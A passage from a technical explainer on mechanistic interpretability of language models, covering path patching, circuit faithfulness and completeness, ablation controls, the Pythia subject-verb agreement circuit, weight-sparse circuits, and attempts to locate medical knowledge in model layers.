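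The researchers can also patch in the other direction. If they put 2.38 into the run on the referee sentence, the difference might rise only from 1.5 to 2.0, perhaps because later parts of the model also need information from "doctor". The first direction tests whether the neuron's information is necessary, and the second tests whether it is sufficient. A weakness of restoring a whole circuit this way, as Miller and colleagues point out, is that the restored activations can also affect the output through connections outside the circuit.

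Patching a neuron or head changes the input to everything that reads from it, whereas path patching changes a single connection. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, also describe this in three runs, which for the edge from head A to the medicine neuron would be:

1. Run the model normally and save every activation.
2. Replace head A's output with its average, keep all the medicine neuron's other direct inputs at their saved values, and record the neuron's new activation.
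3. Run the model with the medicine neuron at this new activation and measure the output.

If head A's average output contributes nothing to the neuron, the neuron's activation falls to 0.73 in the second run, and the logit difference in the third run is again 2.8. Ordinary patching would also have reduced neuron J's contribution, and the activation would have fallen to 0.35.

Researchers can extend the method to a chain of parts by adding one more run for each extra part. They can't easily test every path from input to output, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

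### Measuring a whole circuit

A circuit is necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Faithfulness measures sufficiency and completeness measures necessity. Arora and colleagues define them as

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

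Here $m$ is the quantity to explain, averaged over many texts. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, $\overline{C}$ is everything except the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate unit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Suppose the average logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.4 with everything ablated, 3.4 with the circuit alone and 1.0 with the circuit removed. Then

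$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{3.4 - 0.4}{4.0 - 0.4} = 0.83, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{1.0 - 0.4}{4.0 - 0.4} = 0.17$$

The circuit preserves 83% of the behaviour, and 17% remains without it. These add up to 100% only by coincidence, as two other cases show:

| Situation | Circuit alone | Circuit removed | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
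| Another part of the model can do the same job | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| The circuit lacks an essential part | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

In the second case the circuit is sufficient but not necessary, and in the third it is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who reported only one of the two scores could mistake either circuit for a good one.

Some researchers leave out the baseline and divide the circuit's result by the full model's. The circuit in the example would then score 0.85, almost the same as with the baseline. But if the difference with everything ablated were 2.0 instead of 0.4, the score would still be 0.85, while faithfulness with the baseline would fall to 0.70.

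### Why removing one part can change nothing

Researchers often ablate one part at a time, which can give the wrong answer when parts overlap or depend on one another. Tang and colleagues therefore use two tests. In one, they ablate a single head and keep the rest. In the other, they keep a single head and ablate the rest. The results depend on how the heads share the work:

| Test | Two heads carry the same information | Two heads carry different information, and both are needed |
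|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head | Nothing changes, so both look useless | The behaviour fails, which reveals each head |
| Keep only one head | The behaviour survives, which reveals each head | The behaviour fails whichever head remains, so neither stands out |

Researchers used ablation and patching on a small transformer that learns rules from its prompt. The prompt gives colours for letters, such as pink for D, and examples of a rule, such as "B S D = pink blue pink". The model then has to apply the rule to new letters, which it does correctly 94% of the time. One head copies the next colour into the answer, and the researchers wanted to know how it finds the right colour.

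Keeping only one head at a time revealed a chain of two heads that supplies this head's keys. The same test failed for its queries, so the researchers ablated one head at a time instead and found two other heads. One retrieves the position of a letter, and the other retrieves the position of the rule's symbol. The model probably compares these positions to work out where the letter stands in the rule, so it needs both.

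Neither test works if the model needs two pieces of information and has two copies of each. Ablating one head leaves the other copy of its information in place, and keeping only one head leaves out the other piece. Researchers would have to test heads in pairs instead. The medicine neuron has 84 upstream heads, which form 3,486 pairs, and 18,432 upstream neurons, which form about 170 million pairs.

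Redundancy also limits what researchers can do with a correct circuit. When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information in their circuit, accuracy fell only to 76%, because two other heads also write colours into the answer. Ablating any single head had little effect on accuracy. They describe the circuit as minimal sufficient and do not claim it is the model's only way to do the task.

In self-repair, a later part of the model changes its output in response to the ablation, whereas a redundant head does the same work whether or not the other head is ablated. Researchers can look for self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it. If a head directly adds 1.0 to the logit difference, but ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.3, something else has made up the remaining 0.7. That could be a later head or just the final normalisation step,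 which amplifies what remains when the ablation makes the residual stream smaller.

Tang and colleagues' results are evidence of redundancy, not self-repair. The two extra heads contribute to the answer even when nothing has been ablated, and the researchers measured accuracy after each ablation, not changes in the other heads' outputs. Neo and colleagues suggested that other heads might take over when a head in GPT-2 is zeroed, but they did not test this. A small effect from ablating a medicine neuron would therefore be weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant.

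### Comparing with other neurons

A large effect can mislead too, because removing almost any part of a model may do some damage. Researchers need to compare it with the effect of removing a similar set of neurons unrelated to the concept.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, did this for neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as the agent (who did something) and the time (when it happened). They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a small output layer to find the answers to questions like "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. Then they set the role-selective neurons to zero and tested the model again without further training. They scored answers with F1, which here measures the overlap between the words the model picked and the correct ones. The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, on questions about agents:

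| Model | Agent neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 | +0.1 |

In GPT-2 small, the damage clearly depends on which neurons the researchers removed, not how many. In GPT-2 medium, the effect is barely larger than its standard deviation of 0.7 over five runs, even though the researchers chose the neurons the same way. Time neurons showed the opposite pattern, with a loss of 0.5 points on time questions in GPT-2 small and 3.9 in GPT-2 medium. Selective neurons can therefore still matter in a larger model, but a result from one model may not hold even for the next size up.

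The researchers also trained four models of their own and zeroed the neurons in them before fine-tuning. This tests whether a model needs the neurons to learn the task, not whether it uses them afterwards. In the largest of these models, zeroing the agent neurons raised the agent score by 14.4 points. The researchers suggest that the neurons had been interfering with the task, but the result comes from a single training run.

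Random neurons are a fairly weak control because most MLP neurons are nearly inactive on any given text, so setting them to zero changes little, whatever their role. Griffiths and Musolesi do not describe how they matched the random neurons to the selective ones. A better comparison for a medicine neuron would be neurons in the same layer that match its activity on medical text but are equally active on other text.

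Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the control into their measure of necessity. They draw a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of parts of each type, and calculate

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 30% without the circuit and to 75% without the control set. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points, but removing the control set lowers it by 15, so the circuit is responsible for 45 points of the drop. Dividing 45 by the original 90 gives a necessity of 0.5.

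They also compared each task's circuit with the circuits for five other tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. This is a harder test than comparing with random parts, because ablating a part that every task needs would do far more damage than ablating a random one. When circuits consisted of heads and whole MLP layers, chosen using integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP scores, the gap was 5.4 points. For circuits made of neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, so these circuits were much more specific to their tasks.

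The neuron circuits Li and Subramani found varied from one prompt to the next. They put a neuron in a task's circuit if it was among the top-scoring 10% on at least half of the prompts. Such neurons typically made up only about 4% of the top-scoring neurons on a single prompt. A circuit from one medical sentence could therefore share few neurons with a circuit from another.

### How much the score depends on the test

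Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, for sentences about Mary and John. They reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways, some scores were above 100% and others below 0%.

Ablating edges outside the circuit gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads and layers. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token position than when treating each position separately. The test closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific edges at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%. This is probably because the circuit leaves out parts that favour the wrong answer, as with Matryoshka attribution's score of 5.6.

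A circuit's score, as a percentage of the full model's logit difference, also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the averages gives 89%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. On individual prompts, the scores varied widely, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

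The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. The model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Earlier researchers had judged three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used or approximated resampling. All three scored perfectly when judged against the resampling circuit.

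The circuit also depends on the algorithm used to find it. Li and Subramani compared neuron circuits found by RelP and by integrated gradients for the same model and task. On average, the two circuits shared only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either. Some conclusions are more robust than the scores, however. Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and layers were not specific to a task, whether they used zero or mean ablation.

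Miller and colleagues advise researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to test a circuit as they propose it. If the circuit consists of edges, they should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, they should ablate at those positions. They should also report the circuit's worst-case performance. There is often no single correct ablation, so researchers have to decide what they want the circuit to explain. With zero ablation, the circuit would include the mechanism by which the model works out that a name should come next. With mean ablation over similar sentences, researchers would take that mechanism for granted and test only how the model chooses the name.

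### Tests for a medicine neuron

A claim that a neuron helps a model process medical text would need at least the following tests, all on text that the researchers did not use to find the neuron:

- **Ablate the neuron on medical and other text.** The replacement value should come from mixed text, and predictions should get worse mainly on medical text.
- **Repeat this with another kind of ablation.** An effect that appears only with zero ablation may be spoofing.
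- **Ablate comparable neurons.** These should include equally active neurons from the same layer and neurons selective for another subject, such as law.
- **Ablate the neuron together with other medicine neurons.** If the group matters much more than its members do separately, the neurons are probably redundant.
- **Path-patch each proposed connection.** Ablating head A is not enough to show that it acts through the medicine neuron.
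- **Measure the faithfulness and completeness of the whole circuit.** The results should include the spread across prompts as well as the average.

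## What do finished circuits in small models look like?

The medicine neuron in the worked examples is invented, but researchers have traced a few real circuits almost completely. One, in Pythia-1B, helps the model choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Another, in a sparse model that OpenAI trained on code, closes a quotation mark. Both have few enough parts for a person to examine each one.

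### Building the agreement circuit

Yao and colleagues gave Pythia-1B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The guard near the doctors", where the next word should be "is", not "are". They paired each one with a version that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural ("The guards near the doctors"). They used 400 pairs to find the circuit and another 192 to test it.

Their measure is the agreement gap, the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. It averages 3.48 in the fully trained model, so the right form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. The researchers took four steps to find the parts that carry the number from "guard" to "doctors" and turn it into a choice of verb:

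1. **Score the neurons.** They ran RelP with a baseline of zero on every MLP neuron at the subject, the preposition and the last word. Each position took about 40 seconds on one GPU. Integrated gradients, which they ran as a check, agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons.
2. **Find the head.** They replaced each head's output at the last word, first with its average and then with its value on the twin sentence. L13 H7 (head 7 in layer 13, counting both from zero) scored 67% on the weaker of the two tests. The runner-up, L15 H2, scored 14%.
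3. **Route the neurons through the heads.** For a neuron at the subject, they swapped in its activation from the twin and measured the change in the gap. Then they repeated the swap while holding a head's value input from that position at its original setting. If the first swap changes the gap by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, the other 0.4 passes through the head. For a neuron after the head, they swapped the head's output and then restored the neuron.
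4. **Prune.** They started with 21 neurons and removed one at a time, always the one that mattered least to the circuit's scores. They stopped after three.

The finished circuit has 18 neurons and one head:

| Part | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 | Subject | Active on plural nouns |
| Head L13 H7 | Reads from earlier words, writes at the last word | Carries the number |
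| Three neurons in layer 14 | Last word | Favour the correct verb |
| Five neurons in layers 14 and 15 | Last word | Favour the wrong verb |

The researchers tested the first ten on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 non-nouns. The most active one averaged 3.55 on plurals, −0.11 on singulars and −0.09 on non-nouns. None of the ten responds much to singular nouns, so singular appears to be the default.

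After the head, one layer-14 neuron has an average activation of 2.88 when the subject is plural and −0.06 when it is singular. It raises the logits of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers those of "is", "was" and "has". Another neuron does the reverse. Five neurons favour the wrong verb, and they resemble the suppressing neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2. Ablating all five increases the agreement gap by about 25%. Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted the circuit to represent what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer.

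### How much of the behaviour it explains

Necessity here is the share of the gap that disappears when the researchers replace the circuit's activations with averages. Sufficiency is how far the gap moves towards the twin's when they swap in the twin's activations. The rest of the model keeps running in both tests, so this sufficiency is not the same as faithfulness. For the circuit,

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 83\%$$

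The circuit was compared with its "scope", which consists of every neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, attention head L13 H7, and every neuron in layers 14 and 15 at the last word.

| Parts | Gap with averages | Necessity | Gap with twin's values | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons and the head | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| Whole scope, with 114,688 neurons | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
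| The head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |

The circuit does nearly as well as a scope with about 6,000 times as many neurons, but the head accounts for most of both scores. The tests set the head's output directly, which overwrites anything the ten subject neurons send through it. The 78% and 83% are therefore weak evidence that those neurons supply the head with the number. The routing test is better evidence, as is a separate test at the subject, in which about 31 top-scoring neurons were enough to reach 50% on both measures without any intervention on the head.

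The researchers also left the circuit unchanged and replaced the scope's other neurons with their values on random sentences. The gap was 3.54 when the random sentence's subject had the opposite grammatical number and 3.68 when it had the same number, so those neurons add little information about number.

The circuit also works on sentences unlike the ones the researchers used to find it:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
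|---|---|---|
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia sentences come from the WikiText corpus. One is "The symptoms of AML are", for which the researchers wrote the singular version "The symptom of AML is". Sufficiency was also 82% with new subjects such as "nurse" and 85% with 36 new verbs.

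The circuit broke when the researchers put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%. The swap narrowed the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, but on average the model still preferred the original verb. They suspect that the last eight neurons work only directly after a noun. Activations from simple sentences like "The guard" also transferred poorly to longer ones, with a sufficiency of 53% to 59%.

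### One number inside the head

L13 H7 handles 256-dimensional vectors. Yao and colleagues looked for a single direction in them that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction in a set of activations that best controls a behaviour. Averaging only that direction gave a necessity of 71%, and swapping only that direction gave a sufficiency of 71%, both slightly higher than the whole head's scores. Doing the same to the other 255 dimensions gave a necessity of −4.5% and a sufficiency of −3.3%, meaning the model came to prefer the right verb slightly more.

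So for this task, the head sends roughly one number from one word to another. It may well use its other dimensions for different tasks, which these sentences would not reveal.

### What the researchers chose and left out

Yao and colleagues say that building the circuit involved several judgement calls and that a smaller or better circuit may exist. They picked a few of the 21 candidates by hand rather than with RelP, using an earlier analysis of which neurons write along the direction that represents number in the next layer.

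They also left the first MLP layer at the subject out of the circuit. Replacing its output with an average raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82, while doing the same to layer 5 changed almost nothing. They suggest that the first layer works out whether the subject is singular or plural and that the circuit only transports this information, so the circuit may leave out the most important step.

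The circuit also omits L15 H2, which carries a weaker version of the signal, and the neurons at the preposition. By the end of training, L13 H7 reads from both the subject and the preposition. Swapping only what it reads from the subject has about twice the effect of swapping only what it reads from the preposition. The researchers present the circuit as one route through the model, not as its complete mechanism for agreement.

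### How the circuit changed during training

Pythia's saved snapshots let the researchers repeat the search at different points in training, which lasted 143,000 steps. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb in both sentences. Until step 512, the model always preferred singular verbs and got almost no pairs right. By step 2,000 it got 99% right, and at the end it got 95%. The circuit changed much more than that over the same period:

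| Step | Subject neurons needed for 50% | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | Under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The second column gives the smallest number of top-scoring neurons at the subject that together reach at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency. The researchers tested only neuron counts that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the rise from 21 to 41 may be partly noise. The head columns give the lower of each head's two scores.

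Most of the important neurons stayed the same during training, but the attention head they mainly acted through changed. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were also in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. These neurons acted mostly through L15 H7 early in training and mostly through L13 H7 later. Testing only the model's choice of verb would not have revealed this change.

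Comparing ten copies of Pythia-410M with different random starting points showed how much of this was particular to one model. Typical accuracy was 97% at step 2,000 and 92% at the end of training. The eight copies that trained without major problems needed between 345 and 766 subject neurons at step 2,000 and between 6 and 58 at the end, although in two of them the number fell and then rose again.

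The other two copies had spikes in their training loss, and their circuits grew at those points. One kept its ability to choose the verb, but none of the 12 neurons it needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 it needed at the end. The other lost much of that ability, relearned it, and needed 255 neurons at the end.

The leading head changed in six of the ten copies between step 2,000 and the end. In three it moved to an earlier layer, in two to a later one, and in one to another head in the same layer. The researchers found no predictable pattern and don't know why the circuits shrink or change heads. They guess that the early, spread-out circuit acts as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

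A circuit for a medicine neuron would probably be just as specific to one snapshot of one model. Finding a different head in another copy of Pythia would not show that the first circuit was wrong.

### Training a model to have small circuits

Yao and colleagues had to find a few relevant neurons in a model where almost every neuron connects to the whole residual stream. Gao and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by training models in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept every weight at first and gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the model to be nonzero.

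They then wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do each one. Every node has a switch that leaves it on or sets it to its average over the training data. The search adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\text{loss on the task} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes left on}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much each extra node costs. The target loss was usually 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. After the search, the researchers also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's logits, because its probabilities were often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified.

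The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. The researchers also ablated only the circuits, which badly damaged the model's performance on the tasks.

Removing weights after training does not necessarily have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned trained vision transformers and found that their circuits generally became larger.

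### Closing a quotation mark

In the simplest task that Gao and colleagues traced by hand, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Their circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. For text that begins `print("hello`, it works as follows:

1. The opening bracket and quotation mark are a single token, `("`. The first MLP layer reads its embedding and produces two signals. One is positive for either kind of opening quote, so it marks where the string starts. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
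2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends mainly to the opening quote.
3. The same head uses the second signal as its value and copies it to the last token.
4. A positive value there raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises the logit of `')`.

If the string had started with a single quote, only the sign of the second signal would have changed. The four main components (two MLP neurons, a matched query and key, and a value) have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

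The bracket-counting circuit closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head makes the model use two brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as a list gets longer, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. If each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, while a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1 over 10.

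The researchers therefore predicted that the model would use too few brackets on long nested lists. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the averaging step, because the researchers predicted the error without having used it to find the circuit.

The three circuits that Gao and colleagues traced by hand were favourable cases, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In the bracket circuit, some of the parts they left out of the explanation have another 1,217 connections. The circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set also uses more parts, and the researchers describe it as only partly untangled.

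Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, not scattered ones. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models together with dense ones, using learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. They call this result preliminary. In the long run, they hope to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, not to replace the largest models.

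### Do the circuits match the models?

A search that can switch off thousands of nodes might find a combination that gives the right answers in a way the full model never does. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this by training two-layer models on children's stories. He reproduced the main result on two of his three tasks, where sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, only two of his three sparse models did. He then found four reasons to distrust the circuits:

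- **The search can solve a meaningless task.** Drori asked for "is" after sentences about men and "when" after sentences about women, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
- **Attention can disappear.** One head in the full model attended strongly to the person's name. In the pruned model it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value nodes were nearly silent on everything except names.
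- **Nodes can change roles.** One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the full model.
- **The circuit can fail where the model succeeds.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of his 77 successful searches found this shortcut. It always fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

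Part of the problem may be that the final normalisation step amplifies what remains after pruning, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they had in the full model. When Drori kept the normalisation scale at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger. These larger circuits matched the full model better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another.

Drori replaced the missing nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages. He says averages might have given more faithful circuits, but a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. His models were also much smaller than theirs, and he did not test the quotation-mark circuit. He blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

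One commenter on his post disputed a detail, saying that in "our experiments" using averages had generally given smaller circuits than using zeros. The same commenter found the evidence that nodes change roles very clear. Another commenter proposed a harder test, in which an adversary chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to ablate, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination.

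Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. In early experiments, replacing the missing nodes with values from random training text was a much harder test than replacing them with averages. Their strongest evidence is the bracket-counting prediction, which held in the full model. The quotation-mark circuit has less evidence of that kind.

Drori's criticism applies less to the Pythia circuit. Yao and colleagues found the circuit mostly by scoring neurons in the intact model, and they tested it with nearly all the rest of the model still running. It also works on sentences from Wikipedia, where a shortcut specific to one template would probably fail.

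### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to change as little of the model as possible. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They gave a language model the most affected passages and asked it to write short Python functions describing them. For one weight in a model trained on stories, the affected words included "called", "shouted" and "voice".

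To score a function, they removed the weight and restored it only where the function was true, and then only where it was false. If the first test recovers 80% of the performance lost by removing the weight and the second recovers 10%, the score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so 80%. A weight passed if its function scored at least 75% and was true on no more than half of the text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
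|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the most reliable, because a weight counted only if its average result over ten samples of new text passed by more than chance variation would explain. The range of 12% to 31% in the abstract matches none of the columns. A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column.

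On the strictest test, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse code model have no reliable description. The pass rate was higher, about a quarter, for weights in the sparse models that have a large effect on the loss. Even a good description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases. The 0.4% figure for Pythia-70M also suggests there is little point in reading a medicine neuron's weights one by one in an ordinary model.

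### What medicine lacks

Both circuits perform narrow tasks with a clear right answer. Grammar determines whether "is" or "are" comes next, and Python's rules determine which quotation mark closes a string. Researchers can therefore measure success with one number. They can also write as many test cases as they like and make a second version of each by changing a single token.

The concept of medicine doesn't determine a correct next word in the way that grammar can determine "is". After "The doctor examined the injured", the next word could be "patient", "man" or "knee". Replacing "doctor" with "referee" makes the sentence less medical, but it also changes the person's job, the likely setting and the purpose of the examination. A circuit that explains the difference between the two sentences might reflect any of these changes.

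Researchers could choose a narrower medical task with a right answer, such as predicting "insulin" after a sentence about diabetes, and follow the same steps, but they would only find a circuit for one fact about one drug. The agreement circuit covers a much simpler rule, yet adding the word "often" halved its sufficiency.

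## Where in a language model is medical knowledge found?

Researchers can look for medical knowledge without tracing a circuit by removing or replacing a layer or a set of neurons and measuring whether the model still answers medical questions correctly. This is quicker than building a circuit, and researchers have done it in models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. But it shows only where an intervention has an effect, not what the affected part computes or which other parts it works with.

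### Knowledge maps of five large models

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that handle patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and drug doses. They studied five models with 27 to 120 billion parameters and used four methods:

| Method | What the researchers did | Example for symptoms |
|---|---|---|
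| Clustering | Measured how well a layer's activations group by category, after reducing their dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP | "A patient has headache" |
| Saliency | Averaged the gradients of all the weights in a layer | The main symptom of pneumonia |
| Lesioning | Made the layer pass its input on unchanged, and had GPT-4o rate the damage to the answer from 1 to 10 | The symptoms of lupus |
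| Patching | Replaced the outputs of the layer's heads and MLP with those from another prompt | A common symptom of migraine, compared with epilepsy |

They combined the results into a map for each model. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, numbered from 0 to 79:

| Subject | Layers |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Doses | 0–40, with inconclusive results |

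The researchers conclude that Llama processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, however, most of the same analyses located it in the second half.

The maps may also make the knowledge look more localised than it is. For saliency, lesioning and patching, the researchers marked the layers whose smoothed values were in the top quarter for each model. About 20 of Llama's 80 layers would pass this test even if every layer mattered almost equally. That is plausible, since Llama and GPT-OSS still performed fairly well after losing any one layer.

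For clustering, the map marks where the score rises fastest rather than where it is highest. In Llama, symptoms clustered best in layer 63, diseases in layer 58 and drugs in layer 78, so a map of the highest scores would have put all three in the second half of the model. Even these scores were only 0.16 to 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the clusters overlapped heavily.

The patching scores for doses are hard to interpret. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. But the average score at the best layer was 2.64 in Llama and 7.33 in Qwen, with a standard deviation of 12.29 in Qwen. Scores like these can arise when the two prompts give similar logit differences, because the formula divides by the gap between them. If the differences are 1.0 and 0.9, a patch that raises the lower one by 0.5 gets a score of 5.

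Some of the prompts test general knowledge. For age, the saliency prompt asks when someone legally becomes an adult, and the lesioning prompt asks how long people live around the world. Only the patching prompt involves a diagnosis, comparing a 75-year-old with memory problems to a 5-year-old with memory problems. The study has no map for a subject like law or sport, so the layers it marks might be just as important for any factual question. The researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check the maps against and rely on agreement between the methods.

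The study also examined how Llama arranges medical information within a layer. In layer 37, its representation of age jumps between 17 and 18. Drugs clustered better by medical specialty than by how they work, with best clustering scores of 0.19 and 0.07, although the uncertainty on both is large. In UMAP projections, descriptions of a worsening disease sometimes formed a loop, with late stages of Parkinson's closer to good health than some earlier stages. UMAP preserves neighbours better than distances, so the loops may come partly from the projection.

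### Drug classes in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to study a narrower task, choosing which of two compounds belongs to a drug class. One question is whether ergotamine or araldite is a vasoconstrictor. Replacing "vasoconstrictor" with "bronchoconstrictor" changes the correct answer from ergotamine to araldite but leaves the two options the same.

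The researchers patched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answered 90% of the questions correctly, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model based on Llama, which answered 92%. Both have 32 layers. When they patched the residual stream at the name of the drug class, the effect was concentrated in the first ten layers. Tokens in the middle of the name had a larger effect than the last token.

The researchers also patched MLP outputs. Patching a single layer did very little, so they patched about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the class name, the early MLP layers mattered most. The largest effect there averaged 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the last token of the prompt.

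The residual-stream result is partly built into the method. Patching the stream at a token before the first layer is much like changing the word in the prompt, which has to affect the answer if the model uses the word at all. The effect fades after about ten layers, which is more informative because it suggests that the model has by then moved the relevant information to other positions. The MLP result is better evidence that the early layers process the class name.

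The wording may also explain why the middle tokens matter most. In the researchers' example, the two class names are "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents". Both end in "agents", so patching the embedding of the last token would change nothing. Earlier studies of other kinds of facts found the strongest effects at the last token of the subject. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that models may use a different circuit for drug classes, but the shared endings would be a simpler explanation.

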